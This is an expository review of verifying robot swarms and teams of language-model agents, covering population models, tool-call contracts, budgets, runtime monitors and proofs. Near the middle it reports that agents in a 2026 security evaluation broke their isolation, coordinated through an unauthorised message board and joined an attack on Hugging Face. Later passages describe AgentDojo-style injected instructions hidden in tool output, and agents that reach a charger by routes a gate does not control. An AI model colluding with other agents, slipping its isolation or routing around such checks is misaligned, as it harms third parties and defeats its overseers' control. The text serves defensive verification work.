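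Bortolussi, Cabri and colleagues, in *Verification of Complex Adaptive Systems*, suggest stating goals as proportions when agents may join or leave. This works best when the team stays large. For example, a requirement for at least 70 per cent is unrealistic for three robots, doubtful for ten and nearly always met by a hundred.

The specification Φ, by contrast, is bound to fail, even though the site is empty only 0.8 per cent of the time, as with the earlier team that chose at random at every step. The three robots can reach CCC from every state, and in a finite chain this means that they eventually reach it with probability 1. On average, n takes 1/3 hour to fall from 3 to 2, 7/6 hours from 2 to 1, and 31/3 hours from 1 to 0, so the site is first empty after about 12 hours. With ten robots, the site becomes empty about once every 28 years, but Φ still fails with probability 1.

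The differential equation predicts that the site is never empty, but a team of any fixed size will almost certainly leave it empty at some point if the period is long enough. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only finite periods. Over any fixed period, the chance that the site is ever empty approaches zero as the team grows.

Adding the fluctuations to the equation does not make it reliable for rare events. For ten robots, a bell curve with the right mean and standard deviation gives a probability of about 1.5 in a billion that all are charging at once. The true probability is about 70 times higher.

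### A foraging swarm

In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, Konur, Dixon and Fisher checked swarms of up to 500 robots that collect food. At any time, each robot is searching for food, grabbing it, depositing it in the nest, going home without any or resting. To avoid state explosion, the researchers gave the model checker PRISM a single state machine that counts the robots doing each activity, with equations that determine how many move between activities at each step.

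A robot uses 50 units of energy per step while searching or grabbing, 4 while going home and 2 while resting, and each food item brings in 250. In simulations with 100 robots, the swarm gained energy if the chance of finding food was above 0.5 per step and lost energy if it was below. PRISM then computed several probabilities:

| Property | Probability |
|---|---|
| Energy stays at or above its starting level from step 2,000 to step 10,000 | 0.59 |
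| Food becomes scarcer, and energy exceeds 3 million units at some point and again at the end | 0.31 |
| At least ten robots are searching after step 2,000, if rest periods adapt to the swarm's success | 0.99 |

The first figure, 0.59, appears to be the share of settings in which the swarm keeps its energy, not the chance that a particular swarm does. Konur and colleagues let the chance of finding food range from 0 to 1 and the swarm size from 100 to 500. As they describe the model, its equations fix the course of a run once these two values are chosen. If the chance of finding food had ranged from 0.5 to 1 instead, the figure would have been much higher.

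The equations also replace chance with averages, and the model rounds fractions of a robot to the nearest whole number. For example, a grabbing robot has a 10 per cent chance per step of losing sight of its food. If four robots are grabbing, an average of 0.4 lose it per step, which rounds to 0, so in the model none of them does. Konur and colleagues conclude that they can verify that certain behaviours will always happen, but this applies to the averaged swarm. Dixon reports in *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms* that the results resemble those of the original simulations when the settings are the same, which supports the averages but not the claims about every possible run.

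An exact count model would keep the randomness, but it would have to distinguish robots by how long they have been in their current activity, because they change activity after a time limit. With limits of 50 steps, the model would need about 250 counters instead of five. Parker notes that progress on counter abstraction in probabilistic model checking remains limited.

### One agent in a large population

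The fraction x becomes predictable as the team grows, but an individual robot remains as random as before. Its owner may want to know how likely it is to be back on patrol within two hours. Bortolussi and Hillston answer such questions with fluid model checking. It relies on a consequence of the limit theorem called fast simulation: in a very large population, any few chosen agents behave independently of one another and are affected by the rest only through the average. The method has four steps:

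1. Solve the differential equation for the population.
2. Insert the solution into the rates of a single agent. An agent's rate for an event is the total rate divided by the number of agents that could take part.
3. Make the goal states and the forbidden states impossible to leave, and compute the probability that the agent is in a goal state by the deadline.
4. Compare this probability with the required one.

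Suppose the patrol team has only one charging point for every ten robots, and the others wait. The equation becomes

dx/dt = 4 · min(1 − x, 0.1) − x

and x settles at 0.4. Then 60 per cent of the robots are away but only one in six of these is charging, so each returns at a rate of 4/6 per hour. If all of them are equally likely to return next, a robot is away for more than two hours with probability e^(−4/3), or about 26 per cent. A local specification that requires it to return within two hours with a probability of 90 per cent therefore fails.

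Bortolussi and Hillston tested the method on clients that send requests to servers and give up if they wait too long. They computed the probability that a client gives up within a certain time and compared it with estimates from 10,000 simulated runs. The results agreed closely for populations of 150 and even of 15. The fluid method took about 200 milliseconds whatever the population size, which made it 100 times faster than simulation for 15 agents and 1,000 times faster for 150. The simulated estimates can be off by about one percentage point, which limits the precision of the comparison.

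Close agreement at N = 15 does not carry over to every model. For ten patrol robots that share one charging point, the equation predicts that 40 per cent patrol, and the exact count model gives 39.8 per cent. With two charging points, the equation predicts 80 per cent, but the exact figure is 68 per cent. Two points are just enough to meet average demand, so when more robots than usual need charging at once, a queue forms that the equation ignores. Bortolussi and Hillston acknowledge that the known error bounds are very loose, so an engineer with a small team of robots should check the approximation against simulations or exact counts.

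The method covers only requirements with a time limit, for the same reason that the equation was not enough to decide Φ. *Efficient Checking of Individual Rewards Properties in Markov Population Models* (Bortolussi and Hillston, 2015) extends the method to costs and rewards that an agent accumulates.

### Descriptions that are complete in themselves

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, ask more generally when a description of the whole can do without its parts. They compare such a description to software, which follows its own rules whatever happens to the individual electrons in the computer. Let X be the detailed process, such as the activity of every robot, and Z a summary of it, such as the number on patrol. Z is informationally closed if

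I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing helps to predict another. Someone who knows the earlier counts then gains nothing for predicting future counts by learning what each robot did.

Z is causally closed if two ways of sorting the past produce the same categories. One groups histories of Z that lead to the same predictions about Z, and the other groups histories of X that lead to the same predictions about Z. Rosas and colleagues prove that causal closure is equivalent to informational closure.

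Computational closure compares the smallest machines that predict X and Z as well as their pasts allow. Z is computationally closed if merging states of the machine for X gives the machine for Z. If the summary depends only on the current state of X, the other two closures imply this one, but it does not imply them. Suppose a robot tosses a coin to choose each activity and stores the result one step in advance. An observer sees a random sequence, whose machine has a single state. Merging all the states of the robot's detailed machine gives this one-state machine, so the robot's visible activity is computationally closed. It is not informationally closed, because reading the robot's memory would reveal the next activity.

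These ideas are related to lumpability. One of Rosas and colleagues' examples is the Ehrenfest model, in which gas molecules move at random between two chambers. The number of molecules in one chamber is a Markov chain from any starting arrangement, so it is causally closed. The patrol team with identical robots follows the same model, but with different rates in the two directions. If robot 3 has an older battery, the number of robots on patrol is not causally closed, because knowing whether robot 3 is among them improves the prediction of the next count.

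A closed description can be uninformative. The timetable's constant count of 2 predicts itself perfectly, but its machine has only one state. According to the review *Emergence* (2025), it is unclear how the closures relate to novelty, one of the earlier definitions of emergence. It seems that a description can be closed without being novel, since the number of guards is closed but is not a new concept.

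An engineer who wants to control the team through the count also needs interventions to match at the two levels. Changing the robots and then counting them must give the same future counts as changing the count directly. This condition is central to causal abstraction, which relates a detailed causal model, such as an agent-based simulation, to a simpler one. If the robots are identical, "send one robot to charge" has the same effect on future counts whichever robot goes. If robot 3 has an older battery, the effect depends on which robot goes. Starting from PPP, the remaining two robots leave P at a total rate of 2 if robot 3 is sent, but 3 if robot 1 is sent. A count model fitted to ordinary logs would average such cases and could be wrong for both commands.

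Rosas and colleagues similarly distinguish causal closure, which holds from any starting distribution, from computational closure, which may hold only while the system stays in its usual long-run pattern. An intervention can disturb that pattern. They also caution that conclusions about interventions require full observation of the detailed system, and that without it the closures concern only prediction.

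Closure can greatly reduce the computation a simulation needs. Rosas and colleagues describe a model of refugees who move between locations with probabilities that depend on the locations. Under certain conditions, the numbers of refugees at each location form a Markov chain, so a program can simulate them exactly without following each person.

### Several stable states and local shortages

A single average can describe a state in which the team is almost never found. Suppose each robot reconsiders at rate 1 by looking at three random colleagues. With a probability of 90 per cent it does what most of them are doing, and otherwise the opposite. The chance that most of the three are patrolling is 3x² − 2x³, so

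dx/dt = 0.8(3x² − 2x³) + 0.1 − x

The equation has two stable solutions, with about 85 and 15 per cent of the robots patrolling, and an unstable one at 50 per cent. A large team that starts slightly above 50 per cent ends up guarding well, and one that starts slightly below ends up guarding poorly. The average over many runs that start at 50 per cent is still 50 per cent, although hardly any team stays there. In the equation, a large team also remains in its state for ever, whereas a real team occasionally switches by chance, and a small one may do so often.

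Averages over space can mislead in the same way, because having 80 per cent of the team on patrol is of little use if they are all at the north gate. Bortolussi, Cabri and colleagues point out that existing techniques often record only whether places are adjacent, although the distance between two agents determines whether they can communicate. Counting the agents in each place separately, as in the refugee model, restores some of this information but divides the team into smaller groups with larger fluctuations.

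For example, suppose 100 robots guard ten zones, ten to a zone. The share of robots on patrol falls below 70 per cent only 0.6 per cent of the time across the whole site, but 12 per cent of the time in any single zone. At any given moment, the chance that at least one zone is below 70 per cent is about 72 per cent.

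## Teams of language-model agents

A language-model agent combines a language model with tools, such as web search or code execution, and a prompt that describes its role. In a team, one agent might plan a program, another write it and a third review it. Each agent's prompt is its local specification. For example, a patrol robot's prompt might be "Charge when your battery is low, but never leave the site unguarded."

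Such a prompt does not specify exactly which runs it allows. It gives no number for "low", and a robot that cannot see the others cannot determine when leaving is safe. The model's output is also partly random, so even a precise instruction only makes the desired behaviour likely. Agent i can therefore produce runs that violate Lᵢ, and the engineer has to ask how often they occur.

### How these teams fail

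Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, read roughly 150 traces (records of complete runs) to build the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They applied it to more than 1,600 traces from seven software frameworks. MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories. Specification and system design accounted for a little over 40 per cent of failures, misalignment between agents for about a third, and poor checking of the result for the rest.

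The category behind the first figure also includes agents that disobey a clear instruction or repeat a finished step, so the figure does not measure how often engineers wrote bad specifications. It mixes the two approximations that Altmann and colleagues distinguished, splitting the team's goal badly and failing to carry out the parts. A clearer prompt may help when the goal is split badly, but not when an agent ignores the prompt.

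The shares also vary between systems. *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) used another language model to sort the failures of programming teams into MAST's categories. Over two sets of tasks and two models, the unmodified teams had 538 failures, of which 53 per cent concerned specification, 10 per cent misalignment and 37 per cent verification.

Mao and colleagues then made one change for each category. They constrained single agents by giving each role a contract listing its required inputs and outputs, interactions by giving messages fixed types, and the whole team by adding a state machine that allowed the next stage only after a check. On short programming problems, failures fell from 256 to 92 with GPT-4.1-nano and from 112 to 34 with DeepSeek-V3. On complete programs, they fell from 103 to 90 and from 67 to 29, respectively.

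The test introduced all three changes together, so it cannot show which of them helped. With GPT-4.1-nano on complete programs, the number of misalignment failures stayed at nine despite the typed messages. A message type can ensure that a review contains a list of comments, but not that the reviewer understood the code.

### A preference that appears only in the group

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied groups of 24 to 200 agents in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. Agents met in random pairs, and each picked a name from a shared list. They gained points if the names matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its own recent meetings and was not told it belonged to a group. The groups nevertheless settled on a common name. They also favoured some names over others, even where individual agents had shown no preference in their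 first choice.

A small population model shows how this can happen. Suppose agents start with name A or B equally often, and x is the fraction currently using A. After a mismatch, an agent using A switches with a probability of 40 per cent and an agent using B with a probability of 60 per cent. If each agent has one meeting per unit of time as a potential switcher, then

dx/dt = 0.6x(1 − x) − 0.4x(1 − x) = 0.2x(1 − x)

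x rises from 50 to 95 per cent in 15 units of time. Testing how a single agent reacts to a mismatch would reveal the bias, but asking for its first choice would not.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment to argue that one cannot reliably infer collective behaviour from individual agents alone. In the model above, one can infer it, but only with the right test of the individual and a model of how agents meet. The paper also notes that the agents in the experiment were otherwise alike. Teams whose agents have different owners and goals may behave differently.

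In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a security evaluation coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and many joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes their behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026).

### Contracts over tool calls

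A language model affects the outside world through its tools, so an engineer can specify the tool calls and leave the model's reasoning unconstrained. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) does this in a system called ContrAgent. Each contract has an assumption about tool results, user input, permissions and other agents' actions, and a guarantee that may also refer to the agent's own calls. Both are formulas in a version of LTL for finite runs, since a session with an agent ends.

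A program turns each formula into a finite automaton that reads the calls one by one. Suppose an agent may issue refunds only after approval and only up to $42. The automaton starts in a state where any refund is a violation. An approval moves it to a second state, where a refund of $42 is allowed and one of $50 is not. ContrAgent checks each call before the tool executes it and blocks any call that would violate a contract. It then sends the agent a message saying which rule the call would have broken and, where possible, what to do first.

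This works for safety properties, but not for the requirement that every refund eventually be followed by a confirmation, because no single call violates it. Here, ContrAgent can only remind the agent before the session ends and record a failure if the confirmation never comes.

Xiao and colleagues tested the system on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks with written procedures. Some tasks are allowed under the procedure and others are not. With the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the averages over seven domains were:

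| Supervision | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45 per cent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 per cent. ContrAgent's success on allowed tasks fell to 68 per cent, because a gate cannot make a weak model more capable. On the simplest procedures, those with one or two constraints, the agent completed 93 per cent of allowed tasks without supervision but 78 per cent with ContrAgent, a drop that the averages do not show.

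On recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, the contracts caught about three quarters of the unsafe ones. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules that their contracts did not cover.

A second benchmark, AgentDojo, hides an attacker's instructions in the text that tools return, such as an email. In a replay of recorded runs from 22 models, ContrAgent would have reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 18 to 5.3 per cent. But its list of legitimate recipients came partly from the benchmark's own task solutions, which a deployed system would not have. Of the attacks it missed, 82 per cent involved no malicious tool call, and some of these only changed what the agent told the user.

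On a third benchmark, τ²-bench, the contracts were used to check recorded conversations. Claude 3.7 completed between 25 and 60 per cent of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it completed no task all four times without breaking a rule. Most violations were of a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. When that rule was excluded, the share of tasks completed all four times without a violation was 59, 26 and 19 per cent in the three domains. Whether an agent counts as compliant can therefore depend on a rule that the policy's author may consider minor.

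Each of these contracts constrains one agent, with its teammates counted as part of the environment. Xiao and colleagues leave dividing a team's specification among several contracts to future work.

### Probabilistic contracts in layers

A yes-or-no contract does not express how often an agent behaves correctly. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three contracts, each with a probability. Their example is a service robot that visits care-home residents and brings them water:

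- The user layer checks whether the plan matches the request and the rules, before the robot observes anything. It might reject a visit during rest hours.
- The operational layer checks whether the current surroundings are ones in which the robot may act. It might block a visit to a room that is closed for a medical procedure.
- The functional layer checks the movements as they happen. It might stop the robot when someone enters the corridor.

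Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. Bensalem and colleagues argue that a single check cannot replace the three because each needs information that becomes available at a different time.

Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that the three guarantees hold. The robot is safe if all three hold. As with the success rates of robots that learned their individual tasks, the separate probabilities set a lower limit on this, however the failures are related:

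p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If an engineer can measure how often each layer succeeds when all the previous ones have, they can multiply those rates to get the exact probability that every layer succeeds.

Bensalem and colleagues also give a tighter lower bound, which adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together, but this bound is wrong. Suppose each layer fails 10 per cent of the time and all three always fail together. The formula above gives 0.7, and the three pairs add 0.1 each, for a total of 1, but the robot is safe only 90 per cent of the time. Adding only two of the three pairs gives a valid bound, which here is exactly 0.9. The mistake matters because joint failures are likely when the same language model works in several layers, a risk that the paper describes.

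The probabilities are also hard to estimate. Each step an agent takes depends on the previous ones, so standard formulas for independent samples do not apply. Any change to the model also requires measuring the rates again.

The design constrains a single agent. Its first layer checks whether an authorised person made the request, but it does not check messages from other agents. Those messages may lead the agent to a false belief without containing any forbidden instruction. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that traces each instruction back to a human, but they have not developed it.

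### Budgets that agents pass on

Some requirements for the whole team are easier to divide. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe a research team in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. Their contracts limit what an agent may consume, for example in time, tool calls or tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). An agent that delegates work passes on part of its own budget. If B is the team's budget and bⱼ is the share of agent j, the rule is

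b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

This constrains the whole team, however many levels of delegation there are. Total consumption is a sum, so an engineer can guarantee the limit by checking each agent separately. The same approach works for the average number of robots on patrol, but not for Φ.

In 50 trials with a team of three agents, Ye and Tan found no violation of the rule. But their software checks the rule when it assigns the budgets, so this result mainly confirms that the check works. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it, because the monitor receives a call's token count only when the call ends.

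If a single call can use up to m tokens, each agent can exceed its share by almost m, and n agents together can exceed the team budget B by almost n · m. An engineer who wants a firm limit should therefore keep n · m tokens in reserve. Ye and Tan suggest a reserve of 10 to 15 per cent. For the team budget of 100,000 tokens used in the trials, that is at most 15,000 tokens, which is less than the one overrun of 16,000.

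Budgets are a poor guide to the quality of the work. In another experiment, a pair of agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 problems. With limits on tokens and rounds, they used 90 per cent fewer tokens but solved 37 problems instead of 42. The experiment was too small to show whether this difference was a real loss or due to chance.

### Acting on outdated information

Agents that share a memory can jointly make a mistake even when each one reasons correctly. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gives the example of an agent that reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds preparing a flight booking. Meanwhile, another agent changes the date to 21 June. The first agent then books the flight for the wrong day.

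The patrol robots can fail in the same way. If robot 3 is charging, and robots 1 and 2 each see on a shared board that the other is patrolling, both may leave the patrol and change their own entries. To catch this, the system has to check whether any entry a robot read has changed since the robot read it. Checking only whether two robots changed the same entry would miss the failure, because each robot changed its own.

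Khan formalises this error and three others. A tool may disappear while an agent is planning to use it, an agent may build on a result that another agent later withdraws, and external actions may take effect in the wrong order. Computer-checked proofs show that the detection programs report each of the four errors exactly when it occurs in the formal model.

The two main ways to prevent outdated reads are to lock the data while an agent is thinking, or to check the data when the agent finishes and make it start again if they have changed. In tests, locking multiplied token use by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Checking at the end added about 8 per cent to token use on one type of task and caused no clear increase on the others. Without protection, the error occurred in 1, 35 and 100 per cent of sessions on three types of task, but Khan designed the first and last to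 be extreme cases.

These checks constrain how agents interact through shared data. The proofs assume that a model given the same input always produces the same output. Most deployed models do not, although some systems record a model's outputs and replay them. The checks also cannot detect whether an agent drew a sensible conclusion from up-to-date information.

### Checking a negotiation

Agents with different owners may have to negotiate. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) place a program between two agents. The program checks each message before delivering it. If a message breaks the protocol, such as an offer made out of turn, the program rejects it and returns it to the sender with an explanation. The checks constrain the interaction but leave each agent free to choose its strategy.

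In one task, two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. The first valued A twice as highly as B, and the second had the opposite preference. Giving each agent all of its preferred good yields a total value of 400, while splitting both goods equally yields 300. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 negotiations under each condition with two Llama models:

| Condition | Smaller model: share of best total | Larger model: share of best total |
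|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75% | 76% |
| Protocol | 76% (spread 15 points) | 84% (spread 7 points) |
| Protocol with checks | 78% (spread 8 points) | 83% (spread 6 points) |

The figures cover only negotiations that ended in agreement, and the spread is one standard deviation. The checks made the smaller model's results more uniform, but the change for the larger model is so small that it could be chance. The smaller model's results stayed close to the 75 per cent that an equal split achieves, so obeying the protocol did not lead it to find the best trade.

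A second task was an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is then the best strategy whatever the others do. The agents valued the item at 40, 65 and 90, and the agent that valued it at 90 won every time. That agent always bid 90 with the larger model, but with the smaller one its bids ranged from 75 to 100, and only one in 30 was exactly 90.

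This difference does not show in the outcome, because any bid above 65 wins the item at a price of 65. With other rivals it would matter, since a bid of 75 would lose an item worth 90 to a rival bid of 80, and a bid of 100 would win it at a loss of 5 against a rival bid of 95. A program with access only to the messages cannot check whether a bid is truthful, because the agent's valuation is private.

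In a third task, three agents had six rounds to accept exactly the same division of five jobs, and they succeeded in only one of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao also found a flaw in how they had set up the comparison. The positive results therefore apply only to two simple forms of interaction.

### What separate monitors cannot see

An engineer might try to protect Φ by giving each robot its own monitor, which raises an alarm if it finds a violation. Suppose that only robot 1 charges at the first step in one harmless run, only robot 2 in a second, and only robot 3 in a third. To avoid false alarms, each monitor must accept what its robot does in all three runs.

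If robot 1 behaves as in the first run, robot 2 as in the second and robot 3 as in the third, all three charge at the first step. Each monitor still observes only behaviour that it must accept, so separate monitors cannot allow all three harmless runs and also detect CCC. More sophisticated monitors or accurate clocks would not change this.

The engineer can restrict the robots, as the timetable does. If only robot 1 may charge at the first step, the monitors of the other two can report any robot that breaks this rule. Without such a restriction, the monitors have to share information. For Φ, each must report whether its robot is patrolling and at what time. Delayed reports can only reveal a failure after it happens. To prevent a failure, a robot must ask before it leaves and wait for an answer.

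*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes decentralised monitoring for large networks in which no monitor sees everything. A rule can cover the state of the whole system and the actions of all agents, so the system can persistently break it even if no agent's own program violates it. Agents keep tamper-evident records of their actions and messages. Each link can carry only 128 bytes per step, so agents mostly exchange digests, which are short fingerprints that show whether someone has altered a record. The system uses statistical tests to detect harmful changes in behaviour, estimates which agents contributed most to them, and then adjusts those agents' rewards or programs.

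A digest would not be enough for the patrol team, because it can show later that a robot has not altered its log, but not whether the robot is on patrol now. A single bit per robot would show the others that. A tamper-evident record also does not prove that a report was true when the robot made it.

In simulations with up to 100 agents, the method reduced the share of harmful interactions in 96 per cent of 324 settings compared with agents that had only learned by trial and error. The median reduction was 11.9 per cent. The median delay before detection was 71 steps, which may be acceptable for a slow drift towards unfair use of a shared resource but is too long to prevent an empty site. Alqithami also proves that under certain conditions the long-run share of harmful interactions stays below one, but this guarantee is weak because a share of 99 per cent would satisfy it. The simulated agents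 learned from rewards and were not language models, so the results may not carry over to agents that can agree on a plan in ordinary language.

### Runtime checks or proofs

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, concludes that runtime checks have become the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents. A runtime check doesn't need a model of how the language model works, and the engineer can keep it when the language model changes. Extending it to more agents takes little extra computation, because it follows only the current run and so avoids the state explosion that a proof about the whole team may face.

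However, most of the checks that Dantas and colleagues found cover single steps or short sequences. In one study, agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, even with 94 per cent of unsafe actions blocked, because they found other unsafe routes. ContrAgent's results on SOPBench look much better, but they come from different tasks, with success and safety measured on separate groups of tasks. Settling the disagreement will require comparing the two methods on the same benchmark.

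Proofs and runtime checks both depend on a correct formal specification, which language models cannot yet write reliably. On one benchmark, only 25 to 34 per cent of their translations from ordinary language into a planning language had the right meaning. Dantas and colleagues found no approach that is sound, complete and scalable while also capturing the intended meaning and keeping the agent useful. They gave seven of their nine main conclusions the lowest certainty rating because each of the seven is based on only one or two studies.

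The case for proofs is strongest for the software around the model. As with robots that have learned to drive, a gate can make the chargers work only for the robot that holds the token. If a conventional program ensures that only one token exists, the earlier proof that no two robots charge at once still applies, whatever the language models write.

But this proof no longer establishes Φ. In the original example, a robot that was not charging was always patrolling. A robot directed by a language model may do neither, for instance if the model ends the shift early. MAST includes such premature endings among its failure modes. The gate cannot prevent this, since there is no call to block. The engineer could add a conventional program that patrols whenever the model is idle, and then prove Φ for the combined system, provided the program can always move the robot.

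The gate must also control every route to the charger. If a robot can ask a maintenance agent to switch the power on, the proof about the gate remains valid but no longer covers everything the team can do. The engineer must therefore list the channels through which the agents can act or communicate, and the runtime monitor should raise an alarm when it detects charging that the gate did not authorise.
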